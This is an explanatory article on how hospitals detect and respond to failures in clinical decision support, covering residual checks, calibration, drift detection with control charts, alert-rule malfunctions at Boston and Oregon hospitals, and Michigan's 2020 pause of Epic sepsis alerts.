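# Detecting and responding to model failure in clinical decision support

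## How decision support works, and what it means for its errors to look like noise

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, such as an alert, a risk score or a dose suggestion. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the 1970s, when the programs were slow, connected poorly with other hospital systems and were mostly confined to universities. Much of it now runs within the electronic health record, where it checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations or reminds staff about overdue tests. A clinical alert is a message to a clinician about a patient, while a model warning tells staff or users that the software itself may be unreliable.

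Hospitals need model warnings because decision support can fail while it appears to work. This happens even in the simpler kind of system, which follows IF–THEN rules that people wrote. Sutton and colleagues describe a rule that prompted clinicians to vaccinate people without a spleen, who are more vulnerable to certain infections. The rule looked for the operation, splenectomy, on the patient's problem list (the record's running summary of diagnoses). But 71% of the patients whose records mentioned a splenectomy had no entry for it on that list. For those patients, the program followed its rule correctly, so it showed neither a vaccination prompt nor an error message.

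Predictive systems instead learn a relation between inputs and outcomes from past patients' records. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical early-warning system for sudden low blood pressure, inspired by a commercial product that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The system uses a patient's baseline mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) and heart rate to forecast the pressure for the next 15 minutes. It alerts the clinician if the forecast falls below 65 mmHg.

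Someone who knows what a rule is for can, at least in principle, find a fault in it by reading the rule and tracing its inputs. This is rarely possible with a predictive model. Even a model that is working correctly will be wrong about some patients, so a single wrong prediction is little evidence of failure, and detecting failure requires examining the pattern of errors across many patients.

### Residuals and white noise

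A residual is the observed value minus the value the model predicted. For a measured quantity, with y for the observation and ŷ for the prediction:

residual = y − ŷ

If the model forecasts 72 mmHg and the monitor later shows 68, the residual is −4. Feng and colleagues imagine a manufacturer's specification under which the forecast is within 5 mmHg of the observed value 95% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve around zero, their standard deviation is about 2.6 mmHg. People who work on hospital quality call this ordinary scatter common-cause variation. Special-cause variation is an unexpected change in the system, such as the hospital adopting new guidelines for treating low blood pressure. A single residual of −4 could come from either kind of variation.

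Statisticians tell the two apart by comparing the residuals with white noise, a series with zero mean and constant variance whose values are uncorrelated over time. They do this because any regularity in the errors is information the model failed to use. If the forecasts were 3 mmHg too high every night, for example, subtracting 3 at night would improve the model. *Model Diagnostics*, a textbook chapter on time series, states that when a model has the right form and its estimated parameters are close to the true ones, the residuals have nearly the properties of white noise.

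Many risk scores predict something that either happens or doesn't, such as death within 30 days. Then y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, p is the predicted risk, and the residual is y − p. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has a residual of 0.9 if the event occurs and −0.1 if it does not. There are no other possibilities, so a single yes/no residual can never follow a bell curve, however good the model. What a correct model does fix is the average and the spread. If the risk really is p, the mean residual is

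p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p) = 0

and its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

At a risk of 10%, the residual has a variance of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%. Even a perfect risk model's residuals are therefore not strictly white noise, because their variance changes from patient to patient. Dividing each residual by √(p(1 − p)) corrects this, and the scaled residuals should then have a variance of 1.

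That gives four checks for residuals that ought to look like noise:

1. Their mean is zero.
2. Their variance matches what the model implies, which is p(1 − p) for a yes/no outcome and the specified error for a measured one.
3. They do not correlate over time, which autocorrelation tests can measure.
4. They have no relation to the model's inputs or to groups of patients.

The check against inputs and groups takes the most work, because someone has to choose which ones to look at. OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, recommends plotting residuals against every input and against variables the model leaves out, since a pattern in one of the latter plots suggests that the variable belongs in the model. Hospitals can do the equivalent with patient groups, where errors can be large even if they cancel out across the whole hospital system. *Assessing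 calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* compared predicted with observed risk separately by race, gender, hospital and type of insurer.

The residuals must come from new patients, because an ordinary linear regression with an intercept always produces residuals that average exactly zero and have zero correlation with every input on the data used to fit it, even if the model is poor. A failed check does not always mean harm. According to OTexts, forecasts with correlated errors can still be right on average, though their margins of error will usually be wider than necessary. Residuals that don't look like noise are therefore a reason to investigate, though the problem may be minor.

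### A thousand patients at 10%

Residuals for yes/no outcomes are easier to work with in sums than one at a time. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of some complication. If the risks are right, the expected number of events is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. If the patients' outcomes are also independent, their variances add up to 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 90, so the standard deviation is about 9.5 events. The count then follows a bell curve quite closely, which a single residual does not.

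Now suppose that 130 patients have the complication. That is 30 more than expected, or about 3.2 standard deviations (30 / 9.5). Chance alone would produce a count that high roughly once in a thousand tries. Most people would conclude that the true risk in this group is above 10%, and the estimate from these data is roughly 11% to 15%.

Real patients have different risks, but the same method works. Add up all the residuals and divide by the square root of the summed variances:

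z = Σ(y − p) / √Σp(1 − p)

A value of z beyond 3 in either direction is hard to put down to luck.

The same 30% excess is harder to distinguish from chance when there are fewer patients. With 100 patients at 10% risk, the expected count is 10 and the standard deviation is 3, so 13 events would be only one standard deviation high and would not attract attention. It takes about 900 patients for an excess of that size to reach three standard deviations, so a small unit may use a faulty model for a long time before the fault is detectable in its own data. The formula also assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. In an outbreak, one patient's infection makes the next more likely, so counts vary more than the formula predicts, even if the average risk is right.

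### Calibration and discrimination

A model can pass the check on the mean and still be useless. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have the event, and a model gives every patient a risk of 10%. The residuals average zero and have a variance of 0.09, as they should. If patients arrive in no particular order, the residuals don't correlate over time either. Only the check against inputs reveals the problem, because frail patients have more events than predicted and healthy ones fewer. A working model could drift towards this state if a broken data feed filled in the same default values for everyone.

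This useless model even has good calibration, meaning that its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk have the event. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four levels. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction match the overall event rate. Weak calibration also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor too close to the average overall. Moderate calibration requires predicted risks to match observed frequencies at every level of predicted risk. Strong calibration requires this for every combination of inputs, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian. The constant model gets as far as moderate calibration because it has only one level of predicted risk to test.

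The constant model lacks discrimination, the tendency to give higher risks to patients who have the event than to those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the share of all pairs of patients, one who had the event and one who did not, in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had the event, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the constant model scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

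AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would not change the AUROC, but a surgeon who followed the usual 10% threshold would then advise no woman to have the more extensive cancer operation, however high her real risk.

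In a British validation study of two million patients, two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, had nearly identical discrimination, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for QRISK2. Van Calster and colleagues used this comparison in a 2019 paper to show that a well-calibrated model can be more useful than one with a slightly higher AUROC.

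Analysts often check calibration by sorting patients into groups of similar predicted risk, often tenths, and plotting each group's event rate against its average prediction, as *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* describes. This repeats the 1,000-patient calculation for each group. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test is a popular significance test for the same grouped data, but Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because the groups are artificial, the test often misses real faults, and its P value doesn't show the size or direction of a fault. They prefer a smooth curve fitted to data from at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without.

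### How a good model goes bad

A model that passes every check at launch can fail them later, even if its code hasn't changed. Data drift is a change in the patients or recorded inputs the model receives, which alters P(X), the distribution of the inputs X. Concept drift is a change in P(y | X), the probability of the outcome y given the inputs, so the same inputs now imply a different risk.

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. In one of its examples of data drift, a routine software update to mammography equipment slightly altered the images, and an AI breast-screening system began recalling women for further examination at three times the previous rate, although neither the women nor the model had changed. In the hypothetical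 early-warning system, new guidelines for treating low blood pressure would produce concept drift, because the same medication history would now be followed by a different blood pressure.

Data drift does not always make predictions less accurate. If a ward starts to admit older patients, it may simply have more people at high risk, and the model may estimate their risk correctly. More patients then exceed the treatment threshold, which matters for staffing, but the residuals still look like noise. Concept drift does make the predictions less accurate. A fall in measured performance does not show which of the two has happened, and Rotalinti and colleagues note that several kinds of drift often occur together.

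A model's discrimination, or how well it ranks patients by risk, can hold roughly steady while its calibration deteriorates. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study in which this happened to seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. A hospital that tracked only AUROC, which measures discrimination, would have missed the deterioration.

A hospital needs the outcome label, the record of what happened to the patient, to compute a residual. The label arrives in 15 minutes for a 15-minute blood pressure forecast, but it takes a month for 30-day survival and can take years for a second cancer. Feng and colleagues suggest checking how well the 30-day model predicts survival at five days and treating a decline as an early sign of trouble. A hospital can also monitor the inputs or the predictions, which requires no labels but doesn't show whether the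 predictions have become wrong. The 2026 expert group still lists late and sparse labels among the open problems.

### Control charts, and the price of a fast alarm

A drift detector is a statistical procedure that signals when incoming data, predictions or residuals depart from a reference. The oldest is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced for manufacturing in 1924. *What are Control Charts?*, from the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the basic design. The chart plots a quantity over time around a centre line at its normal mean, with upper and lower limits usually three standard deviations away ("three sigma"). A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate.

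If a hospital scores 1,000 patients a month, each at 10% risk, and plots the monthly number of events, the centre line is at 100 and the limits are at about 71.5 and 128.5. A month with 130 events sets off the alarm, but a month with 120 does not. Staff should still look at the points inside the limits. If 25 months in a row are above the centre line and the next five are below it, the pattern has a cause other than chance, even if every month is within the limits.

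If a quantity has a bell-shaped distribution, a point falls outside three-sigma limits by chance with probability 0.0027. This is a false alarm, a signal from a detector when nothing relevant has changed. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a text on statistical process control in healthcare, gives the average interval between false alarms as 1/0.0027, or about 370 points. That is about 31 years if the hospital adds one point a month, and about 15 days if it adds one an hour. A hospital that keeps 50 monthly charts, one for each patient group, should expect a false alarm about every seven months.

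Detection delay is the time, or number of patients, between a failure and the signal that reveals it. Shortening the delay usually raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose the true risk in the monthly example rises from 10% to 12% while the model goes on predicting 10%. The expected count is then 120, which is still inside the limits, and each month has only about a one-in-five chance of crossing the upper limit. The average delay is about five months, or 5,000 patients. Tightening the limits to two standard deviations cuts the delay to just under two months, but false alarms then occur about every 20 months instead of every 31 years. Larger failures are easier to detect, and a jump to 16% would almost certainly cross the upper limit in the first month.

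The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. An unnecessary investigation takes up staff time, and after enough of them people may stop investigating. A long delay exposes patients to bad advice. Charts that add up small departures from month to month (cumulative sum charts) catch slow, persistent shifts sooner than single points do, but they involve the same trade-off between false alarms and delay. No detector can shorten the wait for outcome labels, so with 30-day mortality the five months in this example become six.

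### Detecting the failure, failing safe and telling someone

Detecting a model failure does not protect anyone by itself. The system then has to enter a fail-safe mode, a simpler or inactive state for when its model is not trusted, and someone has to tell the people who rely on it. It makes sense to judge these three steps separately because one can happen without the others. A statistician may notice the drift while the alerts keep firing, or the IT department may switch the alerts off without telling the wards.

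In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) made an early call for medical AI to fail safely. They list an "unsafe failure mode" among the short-term risks of machine learning in medicine. Their example is a system that predicts a low risk of disease when some of the relevant data are missing, without showing the clinician how uncertain the prediction is. They argue that a well-designed system should "refuse to make a prediction either way" when its confidence is low, and that it may need to do the same when it has too little information or when the patient is unlike those in its training data.

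Challen and colleagues describe abstention, in which a system withholds its prediction for one patient while continuing to make predictions for others. Abstention suits unusual patients, but it does much less against concept drift, where patients look familiar and only the meaning of their data has changed. The model's confidence comes from the same outdated relationship as its predictions, so it can stay high while the predictions go wrong. Challen and colleagues also acknowledge that not all algorithms produce a measure of confidence. Their article is an analysis, not an experiment, so it does not show how often a system would abstain in practice or whether patients would be better off.

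A fail-safe mode for the whole system covers the case that abstention misses, but it also has a drawback. If the vaccination rule shuts off, some patients without a spleen will miss their vaccines unless somebody remembers to check by hand. How safe it is to shut the software off depends on what clinicians do without it, and after some years of using it they may do less than they used to.

Challen and colleagues describe automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. A clinician in that position who has not been told that the alerts are off may well take an empty screen to mean that the patient is fine. Feng and colleagues therefore want hospitals to report a model's current performance to its users continuously, and to revise or suspend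 the model when performance drops substantially. They would give this job to a dedicated hospital team, because a vendor monitoring its own product would have a conflict of interest. But a vendor can pool data from many hospitals, and may be able to detect a fault that no single hospital has enough patients to reveal.

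## Alert rules that failed unnoticed

An alert rule written by people can work for years and then stop, often because someone has changed another part of the record system. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four malfunctions in the outpatient record system built by Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Two suppressed reminders that doctors should have received, and each lasted more than two years. The other two produced large numbers of unwanted reminders, and users complained almost at once.

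### Reminders that stopped

One of the suppressed reminders was for patients taking amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that often makes the thyroid underactive. The system was supposed to suggest a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. The rule recognised amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

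Patients who were already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so their reminders still appeared. The rule missed only patients who started later. Because the rule waits a year before showing a reminder, the number of reminders did not start to fall until late 2010, and then it fell slowly as earlier patients came off the drug and new ones replaced them. The fault lasted 39 months. It was found by luck in February 2013, when Adam Wright was demonstrating the system and several test patients failed to trigger the reminder. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

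Wright and colleagues estimated how many reminders had failed to fire by fitting a linear model to the daily firings from before and after the fault. The model accounted for the gradual growth in alerts and for quieter weekends. It projected 33,293 firings for the faulty period, but the rule fired only 23,519 times, a shortfall of 9,774. The number of patients affected was smaller, because one patient can trigger the same reminder many times.

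After this discovery, the team graphed the firings of all 201 active alerts and inspected the graphs by eye. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead stood out because it had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. Somebody had added two conditions to the rule, one on the child's gender and one on smoking status, without specifying which values should count. The software treated the unfinished conditions as false, so no child could meet them. The fault suppressed an estimated 176,708 reminders over 850 days, or about 208 a day. Similar reminders for children aged one, three and four kept firing normally.

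Somebody later removed the two conditions but left no note of it, so the first documented discovery of the fault came more than a year after it had ended. The manual change log had no entry for this rule after 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what happened. They suspect that an analyst meant to edit a different rule.

### Reminders that multiplied

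The third malfunction followed a software upgrade. Programmers had tidied the code that processes reminders, without meaning to change what it did, and reminders began to appear for the wrong patients. Reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests appeared in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy. Across the system, alerts fired 1,240,017 times instead of the expected 380,835. Many users reported the problem immediately, and the hospital fixed it within a few days.

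In the fourth case, a reminder suggested aspirin or another antiplatelet drug (which makes clots less likely) for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. The rule relied on a separate service to identify antiplatelet drugs. After a server restart, a database fault stopped this service from recognizing any drugs as antiplatelets, so the reminder appeared for patients already on aspirin. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days, against an expected 24,751. According to the case description, users began to report the problem almost immediately. But the paper's methods section says the team found both this fault and the one after the upgrade by reviewing firing data, so it is not entirely clear how much users contributed.

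Users may have caught the aspirin fault on the first day, but the reminder kept firing at nearly four times its normal rate for almost three weeks while several teams looked for the cause. The system had no fail-safe mode for this. An empty list of antiplatelet drugs must be an error, so the rule could have checked for one, stopped firing and sent the IT department a model warning.

Doctors can more easily spot a wrong reminder, such as one recommending a mammogram for a baby boy, than notice that a reminder is missing. Complaints also did not always reach the software developers or the hospital's patient-safety leaders. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users often knew about malfunctions while these two groups mostly did not.

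### How common these failures are

The Boston team surveyed chief medical information officers, the executives responsible for clinical software, through their professional association's mailing list to find out whether other hospitals had similar problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields were the most common causes, with 18 mentions each. Twenty-four officers had learned of malfunctions from users, but only six had found any by reviewing reports on how their alerts performed. None were totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were "not very" or "not at all" confident.

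This was a small sample of volunteers, and people with a malfunction to talk about may have been more likely to reply. But officers could only report the malfunctions they knew about, which biases the results toward an undercount.

In 2018, Wright, Ai and colleagues classified a larger collection of 68 malfunctions from 14 sites in the United States in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. They gathered the cases from 92 interviews at five organisations, an online form and their own searches of alert records. The most common cause, with 14 cases, was a build error, in which an analyst entered a correct design wrongly, for example by typing 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age for a chlamydia reminder. Another 11 rules had a faulty design. Ten malfunctions occurred because nobody had added new codes to the rule, and another 10 came from defects in the record software. Seven occurred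 when staff moved rules between the test system and the live one, and the remaining 16 had various other causes.

In 33 of the 68 cases the rule fired when it should not have, and in 18 it did not fire when it should have. Another 14 showed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action, and three slowed the record system down. The figure of 18 is probably too low, because end users had reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and Wright and colleagues note that users are much more likely to report a wrong alert than a missing one. At one hospital, an outside service that advised on imaging orders sent back no results for four days, and nobody complained. The hospital found out because its automated monitoring detected that the rule had gone from over 1,000 firings a day to none.

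### Firing counts as residuals

A rule of this kind makes no numerical prediction about a patient, so there is no outcome to subtract a prediction from. But the number of times it fires in a day does have an expected value, and that gives it a residual:

residual = actual firings − expected firings

For the amiodarone reminder, the residual over the whole faulty period was 23,519 − 33,293 = −9,774. A hospital can compute the residual at the end of each day without outcome labels. It is harder to decide how far from zero it must be to warrant an investigation.

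The simplest model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If a rule fires λ times a day on average, the probability of exactly k firings is

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

and the variance is λ, the same as the mean. The three-sigma limits of a control chart are therefore at λ ± 3√λ.

A rule that averages 40 firings a day has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3, so the lower limit, three standard deviations below the average, is 40 − 19 = 21. A working rule fires 21 or fewer times on only about one day in 1,400. If the rule breaks completely, the count is zero and the chart signals on the first day. If it suddenly loses 30% of its firings, the average falls to 28 and the count is at or below 21 on about one day in nine, so the chart takes about nine days to signal. The lead reminder should have fired about 208 times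 a day, so even a crude chart would have flagged it on the first weekday it didn't fire.

A rule that averages two firings a day is much harder to monitor. The lower limit would be 2 − 3√2, or about −2.2, and no count can fall below that. A working rule has a probability of e^(−2), or 13.5%, of not firing on a given day, so it does not fire about one day a week. A lack of firings is therefore informative only over several days. The probability that a working rule does not fire is 1.8% for two given days in a row, 0.25% for three and 0.03% for four.

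Three silent days in a row are about as unusual as a point outside three-sigma limits. But if staff investigated every run of three, each rule would produce a false alarm about every 15 months, and a hospital with 200 such rules would have one every two or three days. Waiting for a fourth silent day would reduce the hospital's false alarms to about one every 17 days.

Real firing counts vary more than a Poisson distribution would. Clinics are quieter at weekends, and one patient can set off the same alert several times in a visit, so limits based on √λ will be too narrow and cause extra false alarms. Counting patients instead of firings would remove some of this variation. A large residual can result from a change in either the rule or the patients, and it is unclear from the count alone which has changed. The same is true of alert counts from a predictive model, such as one for sepsis.

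This method also can't find faults that have been present since a rule went live, which was true of 37 of the 68 malfunctions in the 2018 collection. The expected count for such a rule comes from a period when it was already broken, so the residuals look normal. Reviewers have to find these faults by checking individual patients, ideally while the new rule runs without showing its alerts to anyone. If 5% of a rule's firings were wrong, the chance that 60 randomly chosen ones would all be right is 0.95⁶⁰, or slightly under 5%. Finding no errors in 60 such firings is therefore fairly good evidence that fewer than 5% are wrong. Reviewers can find missing alerts, however, only by checking patients for whom the rule did not fire.

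### Abrupt stops and slow declines

In *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested six drift detectors on the firing records of four alerts with known malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital. The alerts were the lead, amiodarone and aspirin reminders, and one that recommended pneumococcal vaccination for adults with weakened immune systems.

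| Model | What it looks for | Malfunctions it found |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson changepoint | A date after which a different average rate fits the counts better | Lead, pneumococcal vaccine |
| ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) | Days far from a forecast based on recent counts and recent forecast errors | Lead, pneumococcal vaccine |
| Hierarchical divisive changepoint | Dates that split the record into the most dissimilar stretches | Lead, pneumococcal vaccine |
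| Bayesian changepoint | Dates on which a change is probable, given the counts | Lead, pneumococcal vaccine |
| Seasonal hybrid extreme Studentized deviate | Extreme days that remain after subtracting repeating patterns | Lead, pneumococcal vaccine |
| E-divisive with median | Dates on which the median count shifts, so that single odd days matter little | Amiodarone |

The summary of results doesn't report that any of the six models found the aspirin fault. The models probably differed on the lead and amiodarone faults because one reminder stopped abruptly and the other faded over two years. A hospital using only one of these models could therefore miss a fault that another would catch. Because all four alerts had malfunctioned, the results also can't show how many false alarms the models would raise across a couple of hundred healthy rules.

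False alarms and detection delay were the focus of Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, in *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*. Their method first subtracts the weekly pattern from a rule's daily counts. It then takes the latest 14 days and asks, for each possible date of change, how much better two averages (one before the date and one from it onwards) fit the data than a single average does. If L₁ is the likelihood of the data under a single average and L₂(c) is the likelihood with a change on day c, the score is the largest value of

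log L₂(c) − log L₁

over the possible days. A high score means that a change is likely. The method assumes that the noise has heavier tails than a bell curve, so that one freak day doesn't set it off.

Liu and his co-authors tested this method on 14 rules with 22 known changes. The average detection delay across all possible alarm thresholds was 0.32 days, compared with 0.62 for a method based on Poisson counts. A hospital should expect longer delays, because the average includes thresholds so loose that nearly every normal day would cause an alarm. In simulations, their method clearly beat the others when firings doubled or halved, but its advantage was not statistically significant when they rose by a fifth or fell by a sixth. Because it compares days within a fortnight, it would be unlikely to detect a decline as slow as that of the amiodarone reminder.

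### What investigators found in Oregon

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) examined 226 alert rules at Oregon Health and Science University, which uses the Epic record system. Their data covered five years and 8,300 alert-months (one alert-month is one alert active for one month). One researcher inspected a graph of each rule's firings and identified 21 anomalies. To explain them, the team searched each rule's edit history and change notices and questioned the analysts responsible for it, as well as pharmacists and clinical staff where necessary. They confirmed four malfunctions and found legitimate explanations for eight anomalies, but could not classify the other nine.

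Three of the four malfunctions had clear causes:

- A reminder to give patients their flu vaccine before discharge stayed off for two winters. An analyst had to switch it on by hand each season and was on leave both times.
- An alert about missing height measurements, which staff need for calculating chemotherapy doses, went silent after the hospital discontinued the "department" it applied to, an entry used for scheduling and billing.
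- An alert that directed prescribers of enoxaparin, an anticoagulant, to the correct set of orders fell from 60–100 firings a month to fewer than 10. Routine maintenance of the drug list had replaced the entry that triggered it.

The fourth involved another antiplatelet reminder. In October 2010, somebody expanded the list of drugs that suppress the reminder. It should then have fired less often, but it fired at least twice as often, and nobody could explain why. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four faults. Users evidently do not report every excess of alerts, and a rise from about 200 a month to 400, spread over a whole hospital, may be too small for any one doctor to notice.

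The team investigated 21 anomalies over five years and explained 12, of which four were real malfunctions. That is about five investigations for each confirmed malfunction, which seems reasonable given that there were only about four investigations a year. The nine unexplained anomalies are more worrying. At the confirmed rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would have about one malfunction a year, but if all nine were also malfunctions, it would have nearly four.

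Kassakian and colleagues blame these failures largely on the age of the evidence. Some of the changes were three to five years old, and editing a rule overwrote the old version. Epic could keep earlier versions, but the hospital was not using that option. The Boston team had run into the same problem with its backup tapes. Keeping every version of a rule and investigating soon after a count changes would probably help staff more than a better detector.

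Kassakian and colleagues could apply control charts to 154 of the 226 rules because the others had no stable period to serve as a reference. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 visible anomalies they could be tested on, but also 44 rules that the reviewer had considered normal, which would have meant more rules to investigate. Chance may explain many of the 44. One test checked for eight points in a row on the same side of the average, and with about three years of monthly points per rule, roughly one healthy rule in nine would show such a run.

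The paper reports that the charts had a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) of 29%. Both figures measure agreement with one reviewer's visual judgment, not with confirmed faults. Of the 62 flagged rules, the team confirmed malfunctions in three, and it never investigated the 44 that only the charts had flagged.

### Monitoring since 2018

Hospitals now have more guidance than the Boston team did. *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts* (Wright, Ash and colleagues, 2018) identifies good ways of building, testing and maintaining alerts. Its Delphi study, which collected expert opinion over several rounds, used the classification of 68 malfunctions. But familiar faults have continued to appear. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues,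 2022) describes nine more malfunctions, including both false and missing alerts. All nine involved how a patient receives a drug, such as by tablet, inhaler or skin cream.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, published in August 2025, says healthcare organisations are working to govern and maintain a growing number of alerts that interrupt clinicians. Its definition of malfunction includes alerts that conflict with one another or rest on incorrect medical knowledge. Such an alert may fire at a steady rate, so its firing count would not show the fault. The paper links malfunctions to overrides, in which clinicians dismiss an alert, and override comments can expose faults that counts miss. Five of the 68 earlier malfunctions were found this way, including an insulin reminder that doctors kept dismissing because the patient had already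 received insulin. Frequent overrides can also come from alert fatigue, so they do not prove that a rule is broken.

Some hospitals have therefore changed their practice, and the one that caught the silent imaging service already had automated monitoring before 2018. It is hard to say how many others have it now. Six of 29 surveyed officers had found malfunctions by reviewing alert performance, but the survey is small and old. Wright and colleagues held hospitals ultimately responsible for their own rules but wanted vendors to provide tools for monitoring them in near real time. A small hospital with no programmers can do little monitoring without such tools.

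## The sepsis alerts Michigan switched off in April 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital stopped showing staff the alerts from a widely used sepsis model after nurses reported getting far too many. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The hospital acted within a month of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, whereas the lead and amiodarone reminders in Boston had stayed broken for years. But it is still unclear how far the model had failed.

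### From score to alert

The model comes from Epic Systems, which also makes the record software that the Oregon hospital used. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x's are facts from the patient's record. The b's are weights that Epic estimated from patients at three healthcare organisations, none of them Michigan.

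*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sepsis model used at Michigan scored each adult inpatient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. A hospital committee chose that threshold from Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, explained the score as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours (University of Michigan IHPI, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

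A threshold of 6 therefore produces many false alerts even if the model is perfectly calibrated, because 94 of every 100 patients who score exactly 6 will not develop sepsis in that time. A small change in the inputs can also trigger an alert. Suppose fever has a weight of 0.7, which doubles the predicted odds of sepsis. A patient whose predicted risk is 4% without a fever then has a predicted risk of about 7.7% with one, whether the fever comes from a bacterial infection or from a new virus that was absent from the training data.

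### Nurses raised the alarm

Nurses at Michigan told the hospital that sepsis alerts had risen to a level that, in Singh's account, "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. The published accounts credit the nurses' reports and do not mention a drift detector. As in Boston, an excess of alerts was easier to notice than a shortage would have been. Researchers later counted the alerts, largely because of the nurses' reports.

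### The count at 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the increase was real and whether other hospitals had it too. They collected the model's scores for 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020 from four health systems: Michigan, NYU Langone in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St Louis. Because the pandemic reached the hospitals at different times, they lined up the records by the date of the first COVID-19 case. They applied a threshold of 6 everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

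| Week beginning, in days from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the weeks beginning on day −21 and day 21, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore rose by a factor of

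(1,363 / 6,634) / (953 / 10,159) = 0.205 / 0.094 ≈ 2.2

The fall in patient numbers hid the change at first. A control chart of total alerts, with three-sigma limits based on the eight weeks before the first case, would have an upper limit of about 1,047. The total for day 14 was just below that limit, so the chart would not have signalled until day 21. A chart of alerts per patient would have signalled by day 14 at the latest, when the share was 15% and the upper limit was about 10%.

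These totals cover all 24 hospitals. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals but followed no consistent pattern at smaller ones. At Michigan, the pause coincided with the rise, which supports the nurses' account.

### Was the model wrong, or were the patients sicker?

The people closest to the decision thought the model had become wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, calls the alerts "spurious". It attributes the failure to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is used on, and says that the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, since the same fever now implied a lower risk of bacterial sepsis.

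The 24-hospital study, published four months later and also co-written by Singh, is more cautious. It says that dataset shift could have caused the increase, but that cancelled operations and sicker patients can explain why a larger share of patients had alerts. Planned-surgery patients, who are usually fairly healthy, had largely disappeared from the wards. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed transfer to intensive care. If this explanation is correct, there was data drift, and many of the additional alerts may have been right.

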